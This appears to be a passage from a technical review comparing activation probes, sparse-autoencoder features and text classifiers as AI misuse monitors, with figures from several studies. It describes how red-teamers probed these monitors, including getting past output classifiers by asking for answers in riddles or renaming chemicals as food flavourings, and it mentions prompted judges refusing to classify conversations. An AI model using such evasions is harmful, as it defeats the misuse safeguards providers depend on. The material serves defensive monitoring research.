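Their SAE probe read the last token. For each feature $i$, they compared its average activity in the training examples with label 1 ($T_1$) and label 0 ($T_0$):

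$$d_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} f_i(x_j) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} f_i(x_j)\right|$$

They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference and fitted a logistic regression to them. They tried five methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

Someone who trains many SAE probes and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and only then measured its AUROC on the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidates. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

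Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE features to help more under difficult conditions, so they reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes had no meaningful advantage on average in any of these conditions. Across eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024, newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

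They also examined why Anthropic had found an advantage for SAE probes. SAE probes on the last token beat the raw methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token raw probes on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets, but the max-pooled probes use the whole text and the raw probes use a single token. When the researchers added attention probes on raw activations, which learn how much each token should count, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

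Anthropic had also applied max-pooling to the raw activations, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly. Suppose two tokens have the activations $(3, -3)$ and $(-3, 3)$, and the probe's weights are $(1, 1)$. Each token scores 0. Taking the maximum of each coordinate produces $(3, 3)$, which scores 6, although neither token's activation points in that direction. The maximum of a raw coordinate usually has no meaning because the coordinate has none by itself, whereas the maximum of an SAE feature can indicate that a concept was present somewhere in the text.

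### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested features on a task much closer to live monitoring in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B IT to detect harmful intent, with 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from other datasets for testing.

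Some harmful prompts in the training data included one of four jailbreaks, and the test data used two different ones. The test data also included hard negatives, such as a request to put harmful-looking text in capital letters. The researchers expected a probe with only a few features to generalise better than a probe on raw activations because it would ignore minor quirks of the training data.

The raw probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature did worse, although in some cases it came close after the team trained the SAE further on chat conversations. Combining five or more features closed most of the remaining gap. These small combinations were almost perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts than the raw probe did.

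Max-pooling helped only slightly here. Smith and colleagues think the model already gathers the relevant information at the marker that ends the user's turn, so a probe at that position misses little. These results, along with other problems such as missing or unreliable features, contributed to the team's decision to put less work into SAEs.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) ran a similar comparison for deception, using the same data and the same layer of Gemma 2 27B for both kinds of probe. The features did not clearly improve results. The main exception was when the model was under pressure to cause harm, where they improved some of the individual scores.

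Smith and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result. The model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case the raw probe combines many weaker signals. Or the model may have such a concept that the SAE fails to find. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a case that fits the first explanation. A probe on Gemma 3 1B distinguished test prompts from prompts in ordinary use, but its direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20 with any SAE feature (1 would mean the same direction). A probe limited to a few features would have trouble reproducing such a direction.

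### Do these tests measure the quality of an SAE?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disagreed with part of DeepMind's interpretation in a reply to the post. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of reasonable concepts, not whether SAEs separate those concepts well. He would consider the test fairer if a person read the feature descriptions and chose which features the probe could use.

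A member of the DeepMind team answered that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it counts against SAEs if probes on raw activations can do it and probes on SAE features cannot. This is the relevant point for somebody choosing a monitor. Judging whether SAEs separate concepts well requires other evidence, and two studies from 2026 support Marks's distinction.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting values. When the probe could use five features, the partly random SAEs scored only 3–8% lower. An SAE has so many directions that selecting among them with labelled examples will find some useful ones even if part of the SAE is untrained. Good accuracy from an SAE probe is therefore weak evidence that its features represent real concepts.

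Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations built from known concepts. Raw probes detected the 4,096 most frequent concepts with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Training the probes used labels for every concept, while training the SAE used none, so some gap is expected. But the gap still shows that current SAEs separate concepts imperfectly even when the concepts are directions in activation space.

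Some of the loss comes from the reconstruction error. If $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction of activation $x$, a raw probe's score splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat x + w \cdot (x - \hat x)$$

The autoencoder's features determine the reconstruction, and the error lies outside them. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), one probe's margin (how decisively it classified) was 3.84 on the raw activations and only 1.00 on the reconstructions, so 74% of the margin lay in the error. Switching off the 50 features that best reproduced the probe's score changed 32.7% of its verdicts on the reconstructions but only 2.1% of those on the raw activations.

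Those figures come from applying a probe already trained on raw activations to the reconstructions, so they don't show that features lose three quarters of the useful information in general. Smith and colleagues trained new probes on their reconstructions. These could use whatever evidence the SAE had preserved, and they were usually only slightly worse than probes trained on raw activations.

Linear probes and SAEs may both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trains classifiers on data in which concepts 1 and 2 occur together and concepts 2 and 3 occur together, then tests them on data in which concepts 1 and 3 occur together. Both methods fail when there are more concepts than dimensions. A misuse monitor could have the same problem if a dangerous topic and a disguise each occurred in its training data but never together.

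### Studies that favour features

OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) obtained better results for SAE probes in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used activations from a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about half a million features. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, and wrong answers to factual questions, and to classify film reviews by sentiment. Experts labeled 2,610 passages for harassment and violence.

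The SAE probe used the maximum activation of each of 1,000 features over the text. It generally beat a probe on the last token's raw activations, except on sentiment with few training examples. The last token probably already contained most of the evidence for sentiment, so taking the maximum over the text added noise. With the largest training set, ten features were enough to detect harassment competitively.

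The SAE probes' advantage was less reliable when the test data differed from the training data. Tillman and Mossing compared SAE probes and raw probes that did equally well on familiar data. In two of four tests, the SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar data, and they transferred poorly from English to other languages. The comparison didn't include an attention probe on raw activations, the baseline that removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins in Kantamneni and colleagues' study.

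In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 models were better than raw activations for classifying jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language in several languages. They summed each feature's activity over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and used all the features in a logistic regression. This classifier detected toxic language with F1 scores of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for raw activations and 0.75–0.80 for small selections of features.

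The raw probes in that study also read only the last token, so some of the SAE probes' advantage may come from using the whole text, as in Anthropic's test. SAE probes trained on English and tested on Spanish, Russian or German had F1 scores 15–20% lower than probes trained in the test language. Across the language transfers, the full feature set achieved the best individual scores, but small selections of features scored higher on average and varied less.

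### Personal data at Rakuten

The strongest case for SAE probes in live use comes from Goodfire, a company that builds such systems. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes its monitor for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company whose AI agents receive messages in Japanese and English. The monitor marks names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses so that Rakuten can filter them out before further processing. The report is Goodfire's account of its own work, written with Rakuten employees.

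For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the probes entirely on synthetic messages and had no access to the real ones during development. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model. An SAE converts the small model's activations into 32,768 features, which the probe uses to classify each token. Goodfire compared this method with probes on raw activations and with attention probes on both raw activations and features.

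On real messages, the SAE probe had the highest recall of all these probes, and it lost much less accuracy than the raw probe when moved from synthetic to real data. The attention probes came closer but still trailed it, even after extensive tuning. Including them makes this a stronger comparison than those that use only last-token probes. SAE probes also did better when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled some training data.

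However, SAE probes did not beat raw probes on English-only data. A fine-tuned text classifier, smaller than the model that supplied the activations, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat it when finding at least half of a name or address was enough. Goodfire reports that the SAE probe cost 10 to 500 times less than large language models with similar performance, but notes that raw probes save just as much.

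Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger. The dictionary was eight times as wide as the activations, compared with 32 times in most earlier work, and a smaller dictionary is less likely to split one concept across several narrow features. The probe had to classify individual tokens instead of whole texts, and much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. The published experiments do not show how much each difference contributed, and the result needs an independent test on other personal data.

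The Japanese data does not show that features carry over between languages, because Goodfire trained both the SAE and the probes on text that included Japanese. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that carried over poorly. It detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after they translated the prompts into French. The feature was less active on the phrase in all 15 other languages they tried, and not active at all on the French version. Anthropic's good result on translated prompts may therefore depend on which features that SAE happened to learn.

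### What it costs to compute the features

An SAE probe has to compute features before it can classify. The encoder in Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B multiplies an activation of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with 32,768 rows. This takes about 268 million operations per token, compared with 8,192 for a linear probe on the raw activation, but that is less than 2% of the roughly 16 billion operations the model needs for each token. An SAE with a million features for the same model would need about 8.2 billion operations per token, roughly half as many as the model itself.

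With a ReLU SAE, a developer can avoid most of this computation, because each feature depends only on its own row of the encoder and its own constant. Computing one feature therefore takes about as much work as running a linear probe on that layer. A probe with 1,000 features would take about 8 million operations per token, or 0.05% of the model's computation. The developer has to run the full encoder on the training data to choose the features, but can discard the rows for unused features before deployment.

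This does not work with every SAE. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ most active features for each token and sets the others to zero. Whether feature 12 counts depends on how active the others are, so the software has to compute all of them. Tillman and Mossing had trained a TopK SAE with $k = 64$. For their probes they replaced this rule with JumpReLU, which keeps a feature if it exceeds a fixed threshold $\theta$:

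$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each feature can then be computed separately again. Goodfire instead kept the most active features across a whole passage, which requires running the full encoder. Adding the reconstruction error as an input, as Anthropic did, also requires this.

Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooled probes worked about as well without any such rule. An SAE probe of this kind computes a set of linear scores and takes the maximum of each over the text, and a final classifier then weights and adds these maxima. The MultiMax probe in the Gemini study is similar in structure but learns its directions from labelled examples, while the SAE learns them from unlabelled text. Using unlabelled text is an advantage mainly when labels are scarce or unreliable.

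Training the SAE takes much more compute. Tillman and Mossing's SAE took 136 billion tokens of general text and another 7.7 billion tokens of conversations to train. A provider that already has an SAE for research can add a probe with little extra compute. A provider that would train an SAE only for monitoring would also have to consider training another for its next model.

### Finding faults in the training data

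SAE features can help a developer find misleading cues in a dataset, even if the developer never deploys an SAE probe. Anthropic's formatting cue is one example, and Smith and colleagues found another while preparing their data on harmful intent. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks. All the questions were in the harmless data, and the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks.

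The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes. They had found this one using the SAE, so its removal helped the raw probes too, and the comparison understates how useful the SAE features were to the project overall.

Raw probes can also expose such faults, with more work. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task was to tell whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text. A feature for full stops did surprisingly well, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran a raw probe on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. The tokens it scored highest were mostly punctuation marks, which pointed to the same fault. But a raw probe produces only one score for each text, while an SAE can reveal several separate cues.

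The same study also used a feature to find wrong labels. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases. A probe trained on raw activations flagged many of the same errors, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. A classifier built from one existing feature has little capacity to fit mistakes in its training labels.

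Features can reveal patterns that nobody thought to label. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined 10,000 examples from the Tulu 3 model's fine-tuning data and found that features for mathematics in the prompts tended to occur with features for hope in the replies. This happened because replies to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

The SAE can come from a different model than the one being monitored. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate language model's SAE features to label text, recording up to 100 of the most active features for each token, out of about 262,000. A developer could similarly use a small open model with a public SAE to check the training data for a probe on a much larger model.

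Feature descriptions need checking, because language models usually write them and can get them wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who trusted that description would have mistaken the feature for a spurious correlation and removed it. Reading the passages that activate a feature, as the Anthropic and DeepMind teams did, is safer than relying on its description.

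### When features help

The best evidence for features comes from cases where the developer has no examples of the harm. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) detects unsafe text without using any unsafe labels. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, applying the CVDD detection method to SAE features instead of raw activations raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. Restricting a detector to features chosen by how often they are active on safe text added another 0.119 on GPT-oss-20B and 0.090 on Gemma 4 26B, but made almost no difference on four other models. These scores are still far below those of good probes trained with labels, so this approach makes sense mainly for harms that nobody has collected examples of.

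An SAE probe is worth testing against a raw-activation probe when labels are synthetic or contain many errors. Rakuten's results support this, but the 113-task comparison found no average benefit from features when labels were wrong at random. Features also suit a developer who needs to explain each verdict. Bricken and colleagues built decision trees, which classify a prompt by applying a short series of yes-or-no tests to its features. The trees were less accurate than their logistic regressions, but a person could follow every step.

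A developer with plenty of reliable labels should start with raw activations and include an attention probe. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing the disagreement between Kantamneni and colleagues and Gallifant and colleagues to pooling alone, because the studies also chose features and built baselines differently. It recommends comparing methods on the same model, layer, data and labels, with equal tuning effort. A provider that already has an SAE can run this comparison on its own traffic before deciding whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

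## How do activation monitors compare with classifiers that read the text?

In most published comparisons, the best text classifiers are somewhat more accurate than the best probe but need thousands to millions of times as much additional compute. Probes do about as well as small or medium-sized text classifiers. These results are hard to interpret because the probes and text classifiers were rarely trained on the same data or built from the same model.

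### Guard models and prompted judges

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to classify text. Public examples include Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, in versions with 1 to 8 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues built similar classifiers for their study of high-stakes conversations by replacing the matrix that scores a language model's next token with a linear classifier, then training the whole model on their examples. Such a classifier resembles a linear probe on a model whose layers have also adapted to the task, but the provider has to run it in addition to the model that answers the user.

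A prompted judge is an ordinary language model with instructions to classify a conversation, so it needs no training. Judges often refused to assess the conversations in this study, which McKenzie and colleagues avoided by measuring how probable each judge found two fixed answers, "high-stakes" and "low-stakes". If $\ell_{\text{high}}$ and $\ell_{\text{low}}$ are the logarithms of these probabilities, the score is

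$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{high}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{high}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{low}}}}$$

With values of −1 and −3, for example, $p$ is 0.88. The wording of the instructions can matter a lot, especially for small models. McKenzie and colleagues tried four versions and kept the best one for each judge.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known text classifiers for misuse in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. They then fine-tuned one classifier for requests and another for replies. At every token, the reply classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

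The first version was a pair of classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard that same model. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons. Nobody found one, even counting answers with only half the detail an unrestricted model would give. However, this version would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable.

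For the second version, the researchers used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and a constitution about chemical weapons. With the classifiers, the model blocked more than 95% of a set of generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of serving the model.

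That cost is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices per token. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average input had 19,323 tokens and the average reply had 607. Most of the added cost therefore came from processing long inputs a second time with a smaller model, a step that a probe avoids.

Sharma and colleagues also tested three judges based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One had only instructions, one also had 32 examples, and one wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the judges, caused fewer additional refusals and cost less. Larger classifiers and more training data improved the results further.

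Attackers could get past the output classifier by telling the model to answer in riddles or to replace the names of chemicals with those of food flavourings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore tried an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the prompt and so can see these instructions. Attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The older rate would give about four in 226,000 queries, so the evidence for an improvement is weak, although there is a clear reason to expect one. The exchange classifier also used about 50% more compute.

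### Reusing the served model's computation

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues investigated how much of this compute they could save. They used five models of different sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family and treated the largest as the model that responds to users. They fine-tuned all five as text classifiers on the same 70,000 prompts about biological weapons. The four smaller ones needed about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute as the largest.

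They compared these with linear probes on the largest model and with a method that retrains only a copy of that model's last layer. The served model keeps its original last layer for writing replies. The monitor appends a question about whether the prompt is harmful and uses the retrained layer to complete the answer with "harmful" or "not". The earlier layers process the prompt only once for both purposes, but they must also process the appended question.

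About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions that the researchers had disguised, partly with methods absent from the training data. The other 2,500 came from people who had attacked Anthropic's models and obtained a harmful reply. Many of the harmless prompts looked harmful. The researchers measured log-space AUROC for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

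| Monitor | Added compute, as a share of the served model's | Accuracy compared with the smaller text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean over tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe, exponential moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an appended question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | About the same as the 25% classifier |

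The compute figures for the reused model are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. According to the study's summary, the retrained layer outperformed the 25% classifier, but the detailed results section describes the two as similar. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve performance further. All these versions did slightly worse than a fully retrained copy of the largest model.

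A developer who chose a monitor by its validation loss might have rejected a partly retrained model even when it was the better monitor. On data similar to the training set, the partly retrained models had a much higher loss than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. The partly retrained models were built on a larger model, which seems to have helped on unfamiliar prompts.

The experiment covered only prompts, and the attackers did not know about any of these monitors. It may also have underestimated small text classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that training these classifiers on much more data, or to imitate a larger model, might make them the better option.

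### When false alarms have to be rare

McKenzie and colleagues tested a broader and vaguer concept, the stakes of a conversation. They trained probes and guard models on generated messages, then tested them and the prompted judges on six other datasets, including medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health and attempts to elicit harmful replies.

The probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.929 for the same model used as a prompted judge. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored slightly higher than the prompted judge, 0.887 to 0.877. Fine-tuned text classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters performed about as well as the Llama-3.3-70B probe, but even the 8-billion-parameter classifier uses roughly a million times as much compute per token as the probe.

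The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best text classifier detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text classifiers could be used alone if each alarm directly affected a user. They suggest using a probe as a first filter at a false-positive rate of 20–40%, where it detects far more high-stakes conversations, and passing some cases to a text classifier.

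The results also varied between datasets, which the averages don't show. The probes beat every text classifier except Llama-3.3-70B on the attempts to elicit harm. They did worse than almost all the text classifiers on the mental health posts, and McKenzie and colleagues do not know why.

GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing. When people rated a sample of the conversations, they agreed with GPT-4o in 87% of cases and with each other in 78%. A difference of 0.013 in AUROC is small compared with this uncertainty about the correct labels.

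Adding 32 examples from the test setting to the probe's training data improved it significantly, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter judge. But the researchers did not give the same examples to the fine-tuned text classifiers, so the results don't show which of the two would improve more for a provider with labelled traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a stricter standard, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. The all-layer probe that missed about 1.4% of successful jailbreaks did almost as well as an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than one about a third that size. This may partly be because the probe had a narrower concept to detect and training data designed for the same threat. However, at the same WildChat refusal rate, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either text classifier.

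*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a probe with 12.6 million parameters on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a public model. The probe is a six-layer network instead of a single weighted sum. On BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful and harmless replies, it reached an F1 score of 82.7%. Among classifiers that read the text, WildGuard scored 84.4%, MD-Judge 86.7% and Llama Guard 2 71.8%. The ranking could change at a false-positive rate low enough for a provider to accept.

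*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared linear probes with Llama Guard, a smaller guard model (Prompt Guard 2) and a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks included prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, document or tool result for an AI agent to follow. At the same false-positive rate on harmless text, the probes detected more of these injections than the text-based systems. But the two guard models cannot take descriptions of the agent's tools as input, so they had less information about what the agent was doing.

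### Do activations contain information that the text lacks?

In a strict sense they don't, because a model's layers cannot add information about the text. If $a(x)$ stands for the activations on a text $x$ and $Y$ for the label "harmful" or "harmless", then

$$I(a(x); Y \mid x) = 0$$

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already has the text. It is zero only if $x$ includes everything the model read, such as hidden instructions and tool results.

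Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, state a weaker hypothesis:

$$I(a(x); Y \mid S(x)) > 0$$

$S(x)$ stands for surface properties of the text, such as its words, sentiment and length. The activations can add information to these because the model also computes how the words relate to each other. Sadhu and colleagues tested this by comparing a classifier that only counts words with a probe whose direction is the difference between the average activations of acceptable and unacceptable texts.

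On one collection of regulatory cases that was left out of the training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and the word counter 0.523. Across all eleven collections, however, both averaged 0.728. Activations can therefore contain information beyond the surface of a text, but this does not always make a probe more accurate. A word counter is also a weak baseline because it ignores how the words relate, which a language model that reads the text can take into account.

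The practical argument for using activations is that the served model has already done the difficult work of interpreting the text. Suppose a user asks for help with a poison and writes the request in a cipher. If the model can give a useful answer, it must have decoded the request, and a probe may be able to use the result. A small text classifier might be unable to decode the cipher.

Some evidence suggests that probes pick up different signals from text classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe and a text classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two text classifiers did. McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe's results by averaging its scores with those of some weaker text classifiers. The two methods are therefore useful together, but these results don't show that text classifiers can't detect what the probes detect. The probes and text classifiers were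 also built on different models.

A probe can use only what the model represents at the chosen layer and token, and the best token can differ between datasets. Fomin tested two positions near the end of the user's message, using the same model. On one set of harmful requests, accuracy was 43% at the last token of the message and 65% at the last token before the reply. On a set of prompt injections, the earlier position was better, with 71% accuracy compared with 29% at the later one.

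The model also may not compute everything that a monitor might need. In one example from *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a rule requires a company to delete personal data after 90 days, but the company keeps it for 400 days. A guard model correctly reported a violation, but it still did so when the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one or removed it. Every probe and guard model they tested showed the same pattern. These classifiers had learned what violations usually look like and made little use of the rule.

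Only step-by-step reasoning avoided this problem. A model that reasons in writing can find the relevant rule, compare the two numbers and then decide. Guard models that read the text also failed, so the important difference here was between fast classifiers and slow ones.

Reasoning does not always help, though. In a further test by McKenzie and colleagues, it raised Gemma-3-12B's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.970 to 0.928. The figures without reasoning are higher in this test than in the main comparison, so results from the two are not comparable. The smallest Llama model failed to give a valid verdict in 77% of cases.

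The cheap-monitors study tests the argument most directly, because its linear probes, retrained layer and full text classifier all used the same model and training data. The full classifier did best, the retrained layer came close, and the linear probes were further behind. The activations evidently contained most of the useful information, but nothing that a sufficiently capable classifier couldn't find in the text. Their main advantage for misuse detection is that using them takes less compute.

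This conclusion may not extend to questions about the served model itself, such as whether it believes what it is writing. The answers depend on the model's weights as well as the text, and a separate classifier doesn't have those weights. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations.

### Cost, delay and upkeep

The table compares an activation probe with a separate text classifier. The recall and compute figures come from McKenzie and colleagues.

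| | Activation probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 1% false positives, high-stakes conversations | 43% | 55% for the best one |
| Added compute per token | About 16,000 operations | 16 billion with Llama-3.1-8B, 140 billion with Llama-3.3-70B |
| Delay while the model writes | Almost none | At least one pass through the classifier, more if it reasons in writing |
| Training data | From ten pairs of examples to tens of thousands of examples | Usually thousands of examples or more for a guard model, none for a prompted judge |
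| Use with another served model | Needs new activations and new training | Works without changes |
| Checking a verdict | A score, which can be traced to individual tokens | A score or a written explanation |

Delay is less of a problem for requests than for replies. A small text classifier can read the request while the served model does, and it may finish first. During the reply, a separate classifier cannot evaluate a token until the served model has produced it. A classifier that writes out its reasoning takes longer still. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the reasoning judge wrote an average of 233 tokens about each request and 250 about each reply, which together equal about 80% of the length of an average reply.

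A provider can use the same text classifier for several models and keep it when one of them changes. A probe needs retraining for each new or changed model, although the developer can reuse the labelled texts and only has to compute new activations. Sadhu and colleagues see retraining as an advantage, because they can refit their probe with just ten pairs of examples per dataset after somebody fine-tunes the served model, whereas a guard model does not reflect the change.

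A text classifier's written explanation is easier to understand than a probe's score, but it may not reflect the actual basis for the verdict. Sadhu and colleagues tested a guard model that receives the rules and cites a clause to support its verdict. It cited the correct position 91–95% of the time, yet its verdict hardly changed when they replaced that clause with one that allowed the conduct. A correct citation was therefore poor evidence that the verdict depended on the clause. With either kind of monitor, a person has to read the conversation to check an alarm.

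### What a fair comparison must hold constant

A provider choosing a monitor on a fixed budget can compare a probe on a large model with any text classifier that fits the budget. But testing whether reading activations is itself an advantage requires building both monitors from the same model. McKenzie and colleagues could not fine-tune their two largest models for technical reasons, so their largest fine-tuned text classifier had 12 billion parameters, while their best probe used a model with 70 billion.

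Both kinds of monitor also need the same labelled examples and take similar effort to tune. Changing one training setting raised the 12-billion-parameter classifier's AUROC on one dataset from below 0.7 to around 0.9, far more than the difference between most of the monitors in the study. Training the larger text classifiers took about two to three hours, not much longer than training a probe.

The compute figures should count what each monitor adds to a system that is already running. A judge based on the served model can reuse the computation already done on the conversation if the judge's instructions come at the end. McKenzie and colleagues counted the compute for processing the whole conversation again because their instructions came first. In the cheap-monitors study, appending a question added only about 3%. A probe's compute advantage over this kind of judge is therefore much smaller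 than a factor of millions. A full comparison would also include training compute, since more training could improve a small text classifier without slowing it down.

The choice of threshold can greatly change a result. On the regulatory cases, Sadhu and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.158 for Qwen3Guard with its original threshold and 0.804 after they reset the threshold using ten pairs of examples. A comparison should set both monitors' thresholds on the same harmless traffic, including the specialist questions that real users ask. It should also give both monitors the same input in a suitable form. WildGuard's AUROC rose from 0.785 to 0.875 when the researchers presented each case as a reply instead of a request.

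The test data must be difficult enough to distinguish the monitors. Sadhu and colleagues found that a classifier based on word counts could identify most violations in four of seven public compliance benchmarks without access to the rules. On one of them it reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.784 for their probe. Test examples from the same datasets as the training examples can also inflate a monitor's score. The AUROC of Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when each test dataset was excluded from training.

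A fair comparison of misuse monitors also needs attackers who can adapt to each monitor. Neither of Anthropic's two comparisons of probes with text classifiers included such attackers.

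## What is gained by combining probes with text classifiers?

A provider can run a probe on all its traffic and run a text classifier only on exchanges that look suspicious. Anthropic built such a system for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, using about one fortieth of the compute needed to run a text classifier on everything. In a month of tests on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. People who were paid to attack it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The evidence that the combination saves compute is strong, but the evidence that it also protects better is weaker because it rests partly on very small numbers of successful attacks.

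### Cascades and ensembles

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes (escalates) some of them to an expensive one. In an ensemble, both classifiers score the same exchange and the system combines their scores. If the raw scores are $z_1$ and $z_2$, a weighted average is

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

An ensemble alone saves no compute, because both classifiers read every exchange. A simple cascade saves compute but ignores the first classifier's score once it escalates an exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a production system that combines the two methods. The text classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe escalates, and the final score for those exchanges combines both classifiers' scores.

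The system therefore has two thresholds, $\theta_1$ for escalating and $\theta_2$ for blocking. It blocks an exchange if

$$z_{\text{probe}} > \theta_1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{text}} > \theta_2$$

The weights are Anthropic's. The scores and thresholds in the following example are invented, with $\theta_1 = -1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$.

| Exchange | Probe | Text classifier | Combined score | Result |
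|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about cleaning a bathroom | −4 | Not run | None | Answered |
| Chemistry homework | +1 | −5 | −1.7 | Answered |
| Weapons request that the text classifier underrates | +3 | −1 | +1.2 | Blocked |
| Weapons request that the probe underrates | −3 | Not run | None | Answered |

Combining the two scores corrects the probe's mistake about the homework and the text classifier's mistake about the first weapons request. The probe's mistake about the second weapons request remains because the text classifier never processed that request. If it had, it might have given a score of +6, for a combined score of +1.05, which is enough to block the request.

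The first stage does not have to look for harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast their probe with the topic filter in OpenAI's 2025 safeguards, which checked only whether a text was about biology. (Later sections cover OpenAI's layered system and a cascade for Gemini.)

### What a cascade costs

Let $c_1$ be the cost of running the first stage on one exchange, $c_2$ the cost of the second stage, and $e$ the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. The average cost per exchange is

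$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

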